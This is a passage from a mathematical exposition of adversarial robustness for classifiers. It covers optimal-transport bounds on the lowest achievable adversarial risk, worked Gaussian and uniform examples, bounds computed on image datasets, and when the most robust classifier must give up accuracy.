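It remains to show that classifiers can get down to this bound. Pydi and Jog represent a classifier by the set $A$ of inputs that it labels 1. Write $A^{\oplus\varepsilon}$ for the expansion of $A$, which contains every point within $\varepsilon$ of some point of $A$. The adversary can make the classifier fail on a class-0 input exactly when the input lies in $A^{\oplus\varepsilon}$. On a class-1 input, the adversary fails exactly when the whole ball around it lies inside $A$. Write $A^{\ominus\varepsilon}$ for the set of such points, which is $A$ with a layer of thickness $\varepsilon$ shaved off. The risk of the classifier is then

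$$\tfrac12\Big[1-\big(p_1(A^{\ominus\varepsilon})-p_0(A^{\oplus\varepsilon})\big)\Big],$$

and the best classifier is the one that makes the difference in the inner brackets as large as possible.

Strassen's theorem gives a similar expression for the transport cost:

$$D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1)=\sup_{B\text{ closed}}\big\{p_1(B)-p_0(B^{\oplus 2\varepsilon})\big\}.$$

The transport cost can't be lower than this because any close partner of a class-1 input in $B$ must lie in $B^{\oplus2\varepsilon}$. If $p_1$ puts more probability on $B$ than $p_0$ puts on $B^{\oplus 2\varepsilon}$, the excess can't be matched with close partners. By the theorem, nothing other than such an excess raises the minimum transport cost.

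We still have to show that the two differences have the same largest value, since one shrinks and expands $A$ by $\varepsilon$ and the other expands $B$ by $2\varepsilon$. Given any closed set $B$, let the classifier output 1 on $A=B^{\oplus\varepsilon}$. Shrinking $A$ by $\varepsilon$ gives a set that contains $B$, and expanding $A$ by $\varepsilon$ gives $B^{\oplus2\varepsilon}$, so the difference for the classifier is at least as large as the difference for $B$. In the other direction, given a classifier's set $A$, let $B=A^{\ominus\varepsilon}$. Expanding $B$ by $\varepsilon$ gives a subset of $A$, and expanding it by another $\varepsilon$ gives a subset of $A^{\oplus\varepsilon}$, so the difference for $B$ is at least as large as the difference for the classifier. The largest values are therefore equal, which proves the formula.

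To build a robust classifier from this argument, one finds a set that attains or nearly attains Strassen's supremum and outputs 1 everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of it. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that when the two classes are equally common, some classifier achieves exactly the lowest possible adversarial risk, under mild conditions on the space and the balls. The earlier argument that a trade-off implies a gap works only if such a classifier exists.

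At $\varepsilon=0$ the formula gives the Bayes risk. The transport cost is then the smallest possible probability that $x_0$ and $x_1$ differ. This is the total variation distance between $p_0$ and $p_1$, or one minus the area that lies under both density curves. Half of that shared area is the Bayes risk, because the Bayes classifier picks the class with the higher density at each input and is wrong whenever the other class produced it.

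The formula also agrees with the earlier examples. In the single-threshold example, where the budget is 0.1, one fifth of each class has a partner within 0.2, so the lowest possible risk is $\frac12(1-0.8)=0.1$. In the striped example, every input has a close partner in the next stripe, so the cost is 0 and no classifier has adversarial risk below 1/2.

The narrow band needs a more general formula because its classes are not equally common. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, consider a class 0 that is $T\ge1$ times as common as class 1. Only part of the larger class can then find partners, and the adversary benefits most from the part that is easiest to pair. They prove that

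$$R^*_\varepsilon=\frac{1}{T+1}\Big[1-\inf_{q\le Tp_0}D_\varepsilon(q,p_1)\Big],$$

where $q$ ranges over the probability distributions that nowhere exceed $T$ times $p_0$. In the narrow band the label $-1$ is 19 times as common as $+1$. We can let $q$ be uniform on the stretch from 0.1 to 0.2, next to the band, and pair each $x$ in the band with $x+0.1$. Every pair is then within $2\varepsilon=0.2$, so the transport cost is 0. The formula gives an optimum of 1/20, which is the risk of the classifier that always outputs $-1$.

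### Two bell curves

An example with overlapping classes shows how much an adversary can raise the lowest achievable risk without creating a trade-off. Suppose each input is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, whose mean is $-1$ for class 0 and $+1$ for class 1. The Bayes classifier outputs 1 for inputs above 0. It mislabels an input only if the input lands more than one standard deviation from its class mean toward the other class's mean, so the Bayes risk is $Q(1)\approx0.159$, where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$.

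If the adversary has a budget of 0.5, the threshold at 0 fails on class-0 inputs above $-0.5$, which is only half a standard deviation above their mean, and on class-1 inputs below $0.5$. Its constant-in-the-ball risk is $Q(0.5)\approx0.309$.

Pydi and Jog use a coupling to show that no other classifier does better. If we slide the whole curve of class 0 to the right by $2\varepsilon=1$, the largest distance that has zero cost, it is centred on 0 and shares an area of $2Q(0.5)\approx0.617$ with the curve of class 1. We can pair 61.7% of class 0 with class-1 inputs exactly 1 away, at zero cost. Even if every other pair has a cost of 1, the total cost is only 0.383, so every classifier has a risk of at least $\frac12(1-0.383)\approx0.309$.

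The cost doesn't grow once a pair is more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, so it is better to match part of the distribution closely and ignore how far apart the remaining pairs are. Sliding the whole class-0 curve by 2 would turn it exactly into the class-1 curve, but every pair would then be 2 apart and cost 1, and the resulting lower bound would be 0.

| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Transport cost $D_\varepsilon$ | Optimal adversarial risk | Risk of the threshold at 0 |
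|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.683 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| 0.25 | 0.547 | 0.227 | 0.227 |
| 0.5 | 0.383 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| 0.75 | 0.197 | 0.401 | 0.401 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.599 |

For budgets up to 1, the threshold at 0 minimises both standard risk and constant-in-the-ball risk, so there is no trade-off between them. This holds even though the margin condition fails and a budget of 0.5 nearly doubles the lowest achievable risk. For budgets above 1, the threshold has a higher constant-in-the-ball risk than a constant classifier, whose risk is 0.5. Every Bayes classifier agrees with the threshold almost everywhere, so there is a trade-off at these budgets.

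Bhagoji and colleagues solve the problem in any number of dimensions. Suppose the classes have means $-\mu$ and $+\mu$, and each coordinate varies independently with standard deviation 1. The adversary's best strategy is to shift both classes towards each other by some permitted vector $z$, and the optimal adversarial risk is

$$Q\Big(\min_{z}\|\mu-z\|_2\Big).$$

The metric matters a great deal here. Consider inputs with 100 coordinates, each with a mean of $\pm0.1$. No single coordinate says much about the class, but $\|\mu\|_2=1$, so the Bayes risk is again 0.159. An $\ell_\infty$ adversary with a budget of 0.05 can halve every coordinate of $\mu$, which raises the optimum to $Q(0.5)\approx0.309$. The same budget in the one-dimensional example would raise it only to $Q(0.95)\approx0.171$. At a budget of 0.1 the classes become indistinguishable. (If some coordinates are more informative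 than others, the best classifier under an $\ell_\infty$ adversary can change with the budget, and a trade-off can then appear at small budgets too.)

### An adversary who moves whole distributions

The same adversary can also be described as replacing $p_0$ and $p_1$ with nearby distributions $p_0'$ and $p_1'$, instead of moving each input. The classifier then receives unperturbed inputs from the new distributions. For the two descriptions to agree, "nearby" must mean close in the infinity-Wasserstein distance, $W_\infty$. This is the smallest distance $\delta$ for which some coupling of the two distributions keeps almost every pair within $\delta$. If the distributions are piles of sand, $W_\infty$ is the farthest that any grain has to travel under the best plan for turning one pile into the other.

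Pydi and Jog prove that every classifier has the same risk against both adversaries if each distribution may move by at most $\varepsilon$ in $W_\infty$. Moving every input by at most $\varepsilon$ produces a distribution within $\varepsilon$ of the original in $W_\infty$. Conversely, if $p_0'$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $p_0$ in $W_\infty$, there is a coupling of the two whose pairs are almost all within $\varepsilon$ of each other. The adversary can use this coupling to move each input, choosing the destination at random if the coupling splits an input between several places.

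Other Wasserstein distances limit an average distance instead, which allows a stronger adversary, who can leave most inputs alone and move a few a long way. They give bounds on the optimal adversarial risk of the form $\frac12[1-(W_p/2\varepsilon)^p]$, but Pydi and Jog warn that these are often too loose to use. For the bell curves with a budget of 0.5, $W_p$ is 2 for every $p$, so the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

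Pydi and Jog (2022) show that $D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1)$ is the smallest total variation distance between any permitted $p_0'$ and $p_1'$. When the classes are equally common, the optimal adversarial risk is therefore the highest Bayes risk the adversary can create by moving the two distributions. In the bell-curve example with $\varepsilon=0.5$, the adversary shifts both means towards zero, to $-0.5$ and $+0.5$, and the resulting Bayes risk is $Q(0.5)$.

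The optimal risk is therefore the same whether the adversary announces $p_0'$ and $p_1'$ before anyone chooses a classifier or picks them in response to the classifier. In $\mathbb{R}^d$, both sides also have a best strategy, and together these strategies form a pure Nash equilibrium.

These results assume that any two points have a third point halfway between them, which is called the midpoint property. Without it, even the formula with $2\varepsilon$ can fail. Suppose only two inputs are possible, one from each class, at a distance of 1, and the budget is 0.5. The adversary can't move either input, so the optimal adversarial risk is 0. But the formula would give 1/2, because the inputs are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. Pydi and Jog state their formula for unequal classes without this assumption, so applying it only to spaces with midpoints is safer. Bhagoji and colleagues avoid the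 problem because their cost depends on whether the two balls share a point.

### When adversarial risk is well defined

All of this assumes that the set of inputs on which a classifier fails has a probability. Only measurable sets have probabilities, and these are usually the Borel sets, which we can build from open sets by taking complements and countable unions. Pydi and Jog show that a Borel set $A$ can have an expansion $A^{\oplus\varepsilon}$ that is not Borel. The adversarial risk of the corresponding classifier is then undefined unless we count more sets as measurable. Their 2019 paper avoided this by allowing only closed sets $A$, but *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* gives more general solutions.

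In any complete, separable metric space, the expansion of a Borel set belongs to the universal completion of the Borel sets. A set belongs to this larger family if, for every distribution, it lies between two Borel sets of equal probability. In $\mathbb{R}^d$, the classifier can be more general, because the expansion of any Lebesgue-measurable set $A$ (roughly, any set with a well-defined volume) is also Lebesgue-measurable. This holds because the points at distance exactly $\varepsilon$ from $A$ have zero total volume.

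Under either condition, each classifier has the same risk by the worst-case definition as by the $W_\infty$ definition. For Borel sets, the adversary can also do as well with a fixed rule for moving inputs as with a randomized one. Some researchers avoid the measurability problem by replacing $A^{\oplus\varepsilon}$ with the set of points whose distance to $A$ is at most $\varepsilon$, which is always closed. This gives the adversary slightly too much power. If $A$ is the interval from 0 to 1 without its endpoints, the new set includes the point $-\varepsilon$, which is more than $\varepsilon$ from every point of $A$. In $\mathbb{R}^d$, the two sets give the same risk when both classes have densities.

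### Bounds on image datasets

On a finite dataset, we can compute the optimum by pairing images. Bhagoji and colleagues take the same number of images from two classes, compute the distance between each image in one class and each image in the other, and set the cost of a pair to 0 if the distance is at most $2\varepsilon$ and to 1 otherwise. A standard matching algorithm then finds the pairing with the lowest total cost.

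They used 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, where those classes are cats and horses. Pydi and Jog used classes 3 and 5 of the same datasets and of SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They drew 5,000 images per class at random, except from CIFAR-10, whose training set has only 5,000 per class. Both teams tested $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ budgets and report similar results for other pairs of classes.

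| Source | Dataset | Budget (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagoji and colleagues | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | $\ell_\infty$, below 0.5 | almost always 0 |
| Bhagoji and colleagues | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | $\ell_\infty$, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bhagoji and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, up to 0.2 | 0 |
| Pydi and Jog | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, up to 40/255 | 0 |
| Pydi and Jog | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 3 | 0 |
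| Pydi and Jog | CIFAR-10 with heavy Gaussian noise | $\ell_2$, 3 | 0.25 |

The value is 0.5 because an adversary who can change every pixel by that much can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The CIFAR-10 bounds are zero at the budgets used on leaderboards and remain zero at considerably larger ones. The usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 is a fifth of 40/255, and the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 is a sixth of 3.

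Trained networks do much worse than these bounds at larger budgets. Bhagoji and colleagues adversarially trained networks on the same pairs of classes. Without an attack, the networks were 99.9% accurate on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 97% accurate on CIFAR-10. Under $\ell_2$ attacks, the gap between the networks' error and the lower bound grew with the budget, most clearly on CIFAR-10. Training stopped converging beyond a budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

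A bound of zero means only that no two sampled images of opposite class were within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. It doesn't show that a perfectly robust classifier exists for all cats and horses. High-dimensional samples are sparse, so the bound can be zero even when the classes overlap completely. Suppose every input has 1,000 coordinates, each a random number between 0 and 1, and a coin toss decides the label. No classifier can have a risk below 1/2. But two random inputs are typically about 13 apart in $\ell_2$ distance, and if we draw 5,000 from each class, almost certainly no two will be within 10 of each other. The sample bound is therefore 0 for every budget up to 5. The classifier that attains it has memorised the sample: it labels every point in the ball around each sampled input the same as that input.

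Sample bounds err in one direction on average. The best classifier for a particular sample fits that sample at least as well as the best classifier for the whole population does, so the average of the sample optimum over many samples can't exceed the population optimum. A clearly positive bound is therefore evidence of unavoidable risk, while a bound of zero leaves the question open. (A later section covers bounds that use people's uncertainty about labels instead.)

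Pydi and Jog tried to get more informative values by replacing each image with a cloud of Gaussian noise centred on it. They matched the images as before, then applied the bell-curve coupling to each matched pair. Their bound of 0.25 for CIFAR-10 uses noise with a standard deviation of half the average distance between images of opposite class. They present it as a limit on any algorithm, even one trained with noisy data, but it applies to tests on the noisy images, not the original photographs. At that noise level, the clouds around two images at the average distance are centred two standard deviations apart. The bell curves above were equally far apart and had a risk of 0.159 without an adversary, so much of the 0.25 probably comes from the noise.

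### More than two classes

With three or more classes, counting pairs is no longer enough, because the adversary may be able to move inputs from several classes to a single point. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022) proved in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* that the multiclass problem is equivalent to a multimarginal optimal transport problem, which couples several distributions at once, here one for each class. Solving this transport problem and its dual gives the best robust classifier and the adversary's best strategy.

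Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, worked out the finite case. They record every group of inputs from different classes whose balls all share a point. They also allow a classifier to choose its answers at random. Let $q_v$ be the probability that it labels input $v$ correctly under the worst permitted perturbation. At a shared point the probabilities of all the labels add up to 1, so the values of $q_v$ in a group can't add up to more than 1. The highest achievable robust accuracy is then the solution of a linear program:

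$$\max_{q\ge0}\ \sum_v p_v q_v\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{v\in e}q_v\le1\ \text{ for every group } e,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of input $v$. The optimal risk is one minus this maximum.

Three equally likely inputs, each from a different class, show why larger groups matter. If all three balls share a point, the three values of $q_v$ add up to at most 1, and the lowest possible risk is 2/3. If every two balls overlap but no point lies in all three, every $q_v$ can be 1/2 and the risk falls to 1/2. A randomized classifier achieves this by tossing a coin between the two possible labels wherever two balls overlap. (The printed formulas of Dai and colleagues for these two cases give the accuracy but label it the loss.) A classifier without randomness can be robustly right about only one of the three inputs in either case, so its risk is at least 2/3. The linear program gives a valid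 lower bound for classifiers without randomness, but with three or more classes they may not be able to reach it. With two classes they can always reach it, by König's theorem.

The full program is usually too large to solve. Ten classes with 5,000 images each allow about $10^{37}$ potential groups. Dai and colleagues therefore leave out groups above a certain size, which removes constraints and gives a lower bound on the optimal risk. This is equivalent to making the task easier by giving the classifier a short list of labels that includes the correct one. At the budgets researchers use in practice, these lower bounds came close to an upper bound on the same optimum, so they were nearly tight. Combining the bounds for all pairs of classes gave a very loose bound. Dai and colleagues also found that adversarially trained networks fall much further short of the optimum with many classes than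 with two. However, their optimum is for a finite dataset, so it may be lower than the optimum for the population.

In *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (2024), García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about large groups and found that ignoring them does little harm. They built two algorithms on this idea. One uses linear programming, and the other uses Sinkhorn's method, which adds a smoothing term to the transport problem so that a computer can solve it by repeated rescaling. Both were practical on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

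## When the most robust classifier differs from the most accurate one

The transport formula gives the lowest constant-in-the-ball risk that any classifier can reach. To tell whether a distribution has a trade-off, we also need to know which classifiers reach it. Researchers call them adversarial Bayes classifiers, because they minimise constant-in-the-ball risk over all measurable classifiers just as Bayes classifiers minimise standard risk. There is no trade-off if at least one classifier belongs to both groups. (Below, "adversarial risk" is short for constant-in-the-ball risk.)

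### Why existence needed a proof

An ordinary Bayes classifier is easy to construct, because we can pick the more probable label at each input separately. With an adversary, the label at one point affects the loss at every input within $\varepsilon$ of it, so we have to choose all the labels together, and it isn't obvious that a best choice exists. The risks of a sequence of classifiers might approach a lower bound that no classifier attains, as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on approach zero. For example, classifiers that alternated between labels in finer and finer stripes would not converge to any classifier.

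Bhagoji and colleagues' theorem applies when the two classes are equally common. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021) dropped that restriction in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*. They allow any distribution over inputs in $\mathbb{R}^d$ with two possible labels, noisy or not, and an adversary whose perturbations form a closed ball in some norm. The classifier's regions must be universally measurable, which ensures that its adversarial risk is well defined. The extended version corrects errors in two statements of the conference paper and covers some norms that the conference paper left out.

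Awasthi and colleagues also show that some adversarial Bayes classifier has no very fine structure. Let $A$ be the region where a classifier outputs $+1$, and let $x$ be a point in $A$ such that every closed ball of radius $\varepsilon$ containing $x$ also contains a point labelled $-1$. The label at $x$ matters only for inputs within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If such an input is positive, the ball around it contains $x$ and therefore also a point labelled $-1$, so the adversary can already make the classifier fail on it. Relabelling all such points $x$ as $-1$ therefore causes no new failures on positive inputs and can only help on negative ones. The remaining part of $A$ is a union of closed balls of radius $\varepsilon$.

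In one dimension, Frank (2024) proved in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that if both classes have densities, some adversarial Bayes classifier keeps each label for a stretch longer than $2\varepsilon$ before switching. This explains what happened to the narrow band and the stripes in the earlier examples. Both were 0.1 wide and $\varepsilon$ was 0.1, so a maximally robust classifier could do without any stretch shorter than 0.2. In higher dimensions, Frank shows that the region assigned to either class can be a union of balls of radius $\varepsilon$, but her theorem doesn't guarantee this for both regions at once.

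In *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) based a training method on a similar idea. Their r-Optimal classifier maximises the probability of being correct throughout a ball of radius $r$ around the input, so it is an adversarial Bayes classifier for the budget $r$. Finding one means choosing a region for each label so that the regions capture as much correctly labelled probability as possible, while staying far enough apart that balls of radius $r$ around points in different regions don't overlap. On a finite training set, Yang and colleagues delete as few points as possible to leave differently labelled points sufficiently far apart, then fit a method such as nearest neighbours to the rest. Awasthi and colleagues point out that work of this kind had implicitly assumed that an adversarial Bayes classifier exists.

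### Many classifiers can tie for most robust

In the earlier single-threshold example, $x$ is uniform on $[-1,1]$, the true label is the sign of $x$, and the budget is 0.1. A classifier that outputs $+1$ when $x \ge t$, with $t$ between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, fails on positive inputs below $t+0.1$ and on negative inputs above $t-0.1$. These intervals have lengths $0.1+t$ and $0.1-t$, which add up to 0.2 for every $t$. All these classifiers therefore have the minimum adversarial risk, 0.1.

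A threshold at $t$ mislabels the inputs between 0 and $t$, so its standard risk is $|t|/2$, which ranges from 0 to 0.05 across the minimisers. The minimiser at 0 is perfectly accurate, so there is no trade-off. But minimising adversarial risk alone does not favour this threshold over the others. If training produced $t=0.1$, standard accuracy would be five percentage points lower, and someone looking only at the result might wrongly conclude that robustness required this loss.

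Two classifiers that differ only on a set of probability zero can have different adversarial risks, so we can't define uniqueness for adversarial Bayes classifiers by treating such classifiers as the same, as statisticians usually do. For example, if we take the threshold at 0 and relabel the single point 0.5 as $-1$, the standard risk stays at 0, but the adversarial risk doubles to 0.2 because every input within 0.1 of that point becomes a failure.

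Frank therefore proposed another criterion. Represent two adversarial Bayes classifiers by their positive regions $A_1$ and $A_2$. They are equivalent up to degeneracy if every Borel set $E$ with

$$A_1\cap A_2\subseteq E\subseteq A_1\cup A_2$$

is also the positive region of an adversarial Bayes classifier. In other words, we can relabel the points on which they disagree in any pattern without losing robustness. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent in this sense.

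The thresholds at $-0.1$ and $0.1$ aren't equivalent. A classifier that outputs $+1$ at the single point 0 and from 0.1 upwards has a positive region between theirs, but its adversarial risk is 0.15. Frank proves that, when the data have a density, uniqueness holds exactly if all adversarial Bayes classifiers have the same probability of failing on a negative input. Here the two thresholds have the same total adversarial risk, but their errors fall on different classes. The probability of failing on a negative input is 0.1 for the threshold at $-0.1$ and 0 for the threshold at $0.1$.

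In her noisy version of this example, the label $+1$ has probability 3/4 to the right of zero and 1/4 to the left. Up to $\varepsilon=1/3$, every threshold between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ is an adversarial Bayes classifier, including the Bayes classifier itself. Above 1/3, only the constant classifiers are adversarial Bayes classifiers. There is then a trade-off, because their standard risk is 1/2 and the Bayes classifier's is 1/4.

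In another of Frank's examples, the size of the trade-off depends on which adversarial Bayes classifier we choose. The true label is $-1$ for $|x|\le 1/4$ and $+1$ for the rest of $[-1,1]$. Inputs in the middle are rarer, so only 10% of all inputs have the label $-1$. We compare three classifiers with a budget of 1/8.

| Classifier | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| True rule | 0 | 0.2 |
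| $-1$ only where $\lvert x\rvert\le 1/8$ | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Always $+1$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |

We can label the smaller middle region in any pattern without changing the adversarial risk, because the adversary can push essentially every negative input out of it and no positive input is close enough to be pushed in. Frank calls such a set degenerate. Always answering $+1$ would lose half of the accuracy that a maximally robust classifier can keep. (Her formula for the difference in standard risk, $\frac25(1-4\varepsilon)$, doesn't match the densities she gives, which imply $\frac1{10}(1-4\varepsilon)$.) The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy here, so this kind of uniqueness doesn't guarantee a unique standard risk.

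### When training misses the optimum

Ties also affect whether adversarial training works as intended. Training minimises a surrogate, such as the logistic loss, instead of the number of errors. A surrogate is adversarially consistent for a distribution if every sequence of scoring functions that minimises the surrogate risk under attack in the limit also minimises the adversarial risk in the limit. Meunier and colleagues proved that no convex loss has this property for all distributions. Frank (2024) later showed, in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, that if the data have a density, a convex loss (with mild conditions on its shape) is adversarially consistent exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

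Minimizing a convex loss can go wrong in the single-threshold example. The loss is $\phi(s)$ when the true label has score $s$. Each $x$ between $-0.2$ and 0 shares the midpoint $x+0.1$ with the positive input $x+0.2$. If the score at the midpoint is $s$, the losses on the two inputs add up to at least $\phi(s)+\phi(-s)$, which is never less than $2\phi(0)$ when the loss is convex. A score of 0 is therefore the best compromise at every midpoint.

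One sequence of scores is $f_n(x)=-x/n$ for $x$ between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, with a large positive score to the right of this interval and a large negative one to the left. As $n$ grows and the outer scores become more extreme, the surrogate risk approaches its minimum, but the adversarial risk stays at 0.2, twice the optimum. The small scores in the middle have the wrong sign, so the adversary succeeds on every input between $-0.2$ and $0.2$. The standard risk also stays at 0.1, although a perfectly accurate and maximally robust classifier exists.

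Frank gives two Gaussian examples without this problem. If the classes have the same mean and different variances, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique at every budget. If they have different means and the same variance, it is unique for budgets below half the distance between the means. Any loss that is consistent without an adversary is also adversarially consistent when the two classes lie more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. The general question of which well-behaved distributions have a unique adversarial Bayes classifier remains open.

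These failures come from the loss function, since they occur even with arbitrary scoring functions and unlimited data. The loss function could also explain some of the accuracy that networks lose in adversarial training, even on a distribution with no trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

### Gaussian data with a real trade-off

In the next example, no choice among ties can help. It uses the earlier pair of equally common Gaussian classes, with means $\pm\mu$ and identity covariance. A linear rule outputs the sign of $w\cdot x$ for some vector of weights $w$. An $\ell_\infty$ adversary with budget $\varepsilon$ can move every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction, which changes the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The adversarial risk is therefore

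$$Q\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}\right),$$

where $Q$ is again the upper tail of the standard normal distribution.

Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some linear rule is optimal among all classifiers and give its weights explicitly. The adversary cancels as much of each coordinate's mean as the budget allows. The optimal rule gives each coordinate a weight proportional to whatever remains, so with positive means the weights are

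$$w_i=\max(\mu_i-\varepsilon,\,0).$$

Without an adversary, this is the Bayes rule, $w=\mu$. As the adversary's budget grows, the weights of weaker coordinates shrink proportionally more than those of stronger ones and eventually reach zero.

Let $\mu=(1,0.2)$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$. The Bayes rule uses the sign of $x_1+0.2x_2$. Its standard risk is $Q(1.020)\approx0.154$ and its adversarial risk is $Q(0.784)\approx0.216$. The adversary can erase the difference between the classes in the second coordinate, which then contributes only noise. The robust rule therefore uses the sign of $x_1$ alone. Its standard risk is $Q(1)\approx0.159$ and its adversarial risk is $Q(0.8)\approx0.212$.

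No classifier has an adversarial risk below $Q(0.8)$, because the adversary can shift the class means to $\pm(0.8,0)$. Every classifier with the minimum standard risk agrees with the Bayes rule almost everywhere, so none reaches this bound. The Bayes rule's adversarial risk is about half a percentage point higher than that of the most robust classifier, whose standard risk is higher than the Bayes rule's by about the same amount.

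| Budget | Standard risk of the robust rule | Adversarial risk of the robust rule | Adversarial risk of the Bayes rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| 0.2 | 0.159 | 0.212 | 0.216 |
| 0.5 | 0.159 | 0.309 | 0.333 |
| 0.8 | 0.159 | 0.421 | 0.469 |

The loss in standard accuracy is small here because the first coordinate carries nearly all the information. It can be much larger with many weak coordinates. Suppose we add 99 more coordinates like the second one, each with a mean of $\pm0.2$. The Bayes rule now has a standard risk of only 0.013, but its adversarial risk with a budget of 0.2 is 0.360. The robust rule still uses only the first coordinate, so its standard and adversarial risks remain 0.159 and 0.212. The distribution constructed by Tsipras and colleagues works the same way, with one robust feature and many weak ones.

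Bhagoji and colleagues attribute the trade-off to a mismatch between the adversary's norm and the geometry of the data. If the two match, as with identity covariance and an $\ell_2$ adversary, the adversary's best shift is always in the direction of $\mu$. This shift brings the classes closer together without changing which direction separates them best, so one rule is optimal for all budgets until the classes merge. The mismatch arises because people choose the adversary's norm, and a feature that is useful for classification may be small in that norm.

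### How far the boundary moves

With one-dimensional inputs, we can follow the decision boundary as the budget grows. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the densities of the positive and negative inputs, each multiplied by how common the class is, and suppose the classifier switches from $-1$ to $+1$ at $a$. If we move $a$ slightly to the right, positive inputs just above $a+\varepsilon$ become failures, and negative inputs just above $a-\varepsilon$ stop being failures. At the best position, the two effects cancel:

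$$p_1(a+\varepsilon)=p_0(a-\varepsilon).$$

At $\varepsilon=0$, this reduces to the usual condition that both labels are equally probable at a Bayes boundary. Earlier work derived the condition for small budgets, and Frank extends it to all budgets, provided the densities are continuous at the two points and each label covers intervals longer than $2\varepsilon$. To find an adversarial Bayes classifier, one lists the points that satisfy the condition, forms the possible classifiers from them and compares their adversarial risks, including those of the two constant classifiers.

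For two bell curves with equal variances and equal weights, the best robust boundary is the midpoint between the means at every budget. If the variances differ, the boundary changes with the budget. Pydi and Jog consider two equally common classes centred on zero and show that the best robust rule predicts the narrower class between $-m$ and $m$, where the density of the wider class at $m+\varepsilon$ equals the density of the narrower class at $m-\varepsilon$. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, the Bayes boundary is at $m\approx1.36$. A budget of 0.5 moves it to about 2.35, a shift of nearly twice the budget. The robust rule protects the narrower class but misclassifies much of the wider one. When the means also differ, each of the two boundaries satisfies its own similar equation.

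For two uniform classes, the rule is simpler. If one class is uniform on an interval $I$ and the other on an interval at least as long, Pydi and Jog show that the optimal robust classifier extends $I$ by $\varepsilon$ on both sides and predicts the first class there. Suppose the intervals are $[-1,1]$ and $[-4,4]$ and the budget is 0.5. The classifier then predicts the first class on $[-1.5,1.5]$ and never fails on it. It fails on inputs of the second class between $-2$ and 2, half of that class, so its adversarial risk is 0.25. (The printed theorem gives the share of the second class that fails, without halving it to allow for the other class.)

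A boundary can also move gradually and then vanish. In one of Frank's examples, the positive density falls linearly across $[-1,1]$ while the negative density rises, and positive inputs are twice as common overall. The boundary is at $1/3$ without an adversary and moves to $(1+\varepsilon)/3$ under a budget of $\varepsilon$. Once the budget exceeds $\sqrt{3/2}-1\approx0.225$, the classifier that always outputs $+1$ becomes optimal. The table compares the Bayes classifier with the adversarial Bayes classifier in these examples.

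| Distribution | Budget | Bayes: standard risk | Bayes: adversarial risk | Robust: standard risk | Robust: adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, deviations 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.339 | 0.519 | 0.389 | 0.455 |
| Uniform on $[-1,1]$ and $[-4,4]$ | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.438 | 0.188 | 0.250 |
| Sloping densities | 0.20 | 0.222 | 0.321 | 0.223 | 0.320 |
| Sloping densities | 0.23 | 0.222 | 0.338 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

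With the sloping densities, increasing the budget by 0.03 raises the most robust classifier's loss of accuracy from a negligible amount to 11 percentage points. This extra loss barely improves robustness. At a budget of 0.23, a threshold at 0.41 has an adversarial risk of 0.336, less than half a percentage point above the minimum, and keeps almost all of the accuracy, with a standard risk of 0.224. We therefore can't infer from the existence of a trade-off how much accuracy a nearly optimal robust classifier must lose.

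Frank also gives conditions that limit the loss of accuracy. In one dimension, some adversarial Bayes classifier has all its boundaries within $\varepsilon$ of a Bayes boundary if the labels are noise-free and the inputs have a continuous, positive density on an interval. The same holds for uniformly distributed inputs if the label probabilities vary continuously and cross 1/2 only finitely often. If the Bayes classifier and the adversarial Bayes classifier also have the same number $M$ of positive intervals, with matching endpoints at most $\varepsilon$ apart, their standard risks differ by at most $4\varepsilon MK$, where $K$ is an upper bound on the two densities. This result doesn't apply to the narrow band, because the robust classifier there drops the positive interval.

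She proves that, under some regularity conditions, the number of separate stretches the classifier labels positive or negative never increases as the budget grows. Pydi and Jog's results for triangular densities fit this pattern. For suitable shapes, the optimal region for the narrower class is an interval at small budgets and a half-line at larger ones.

### Unequal classes

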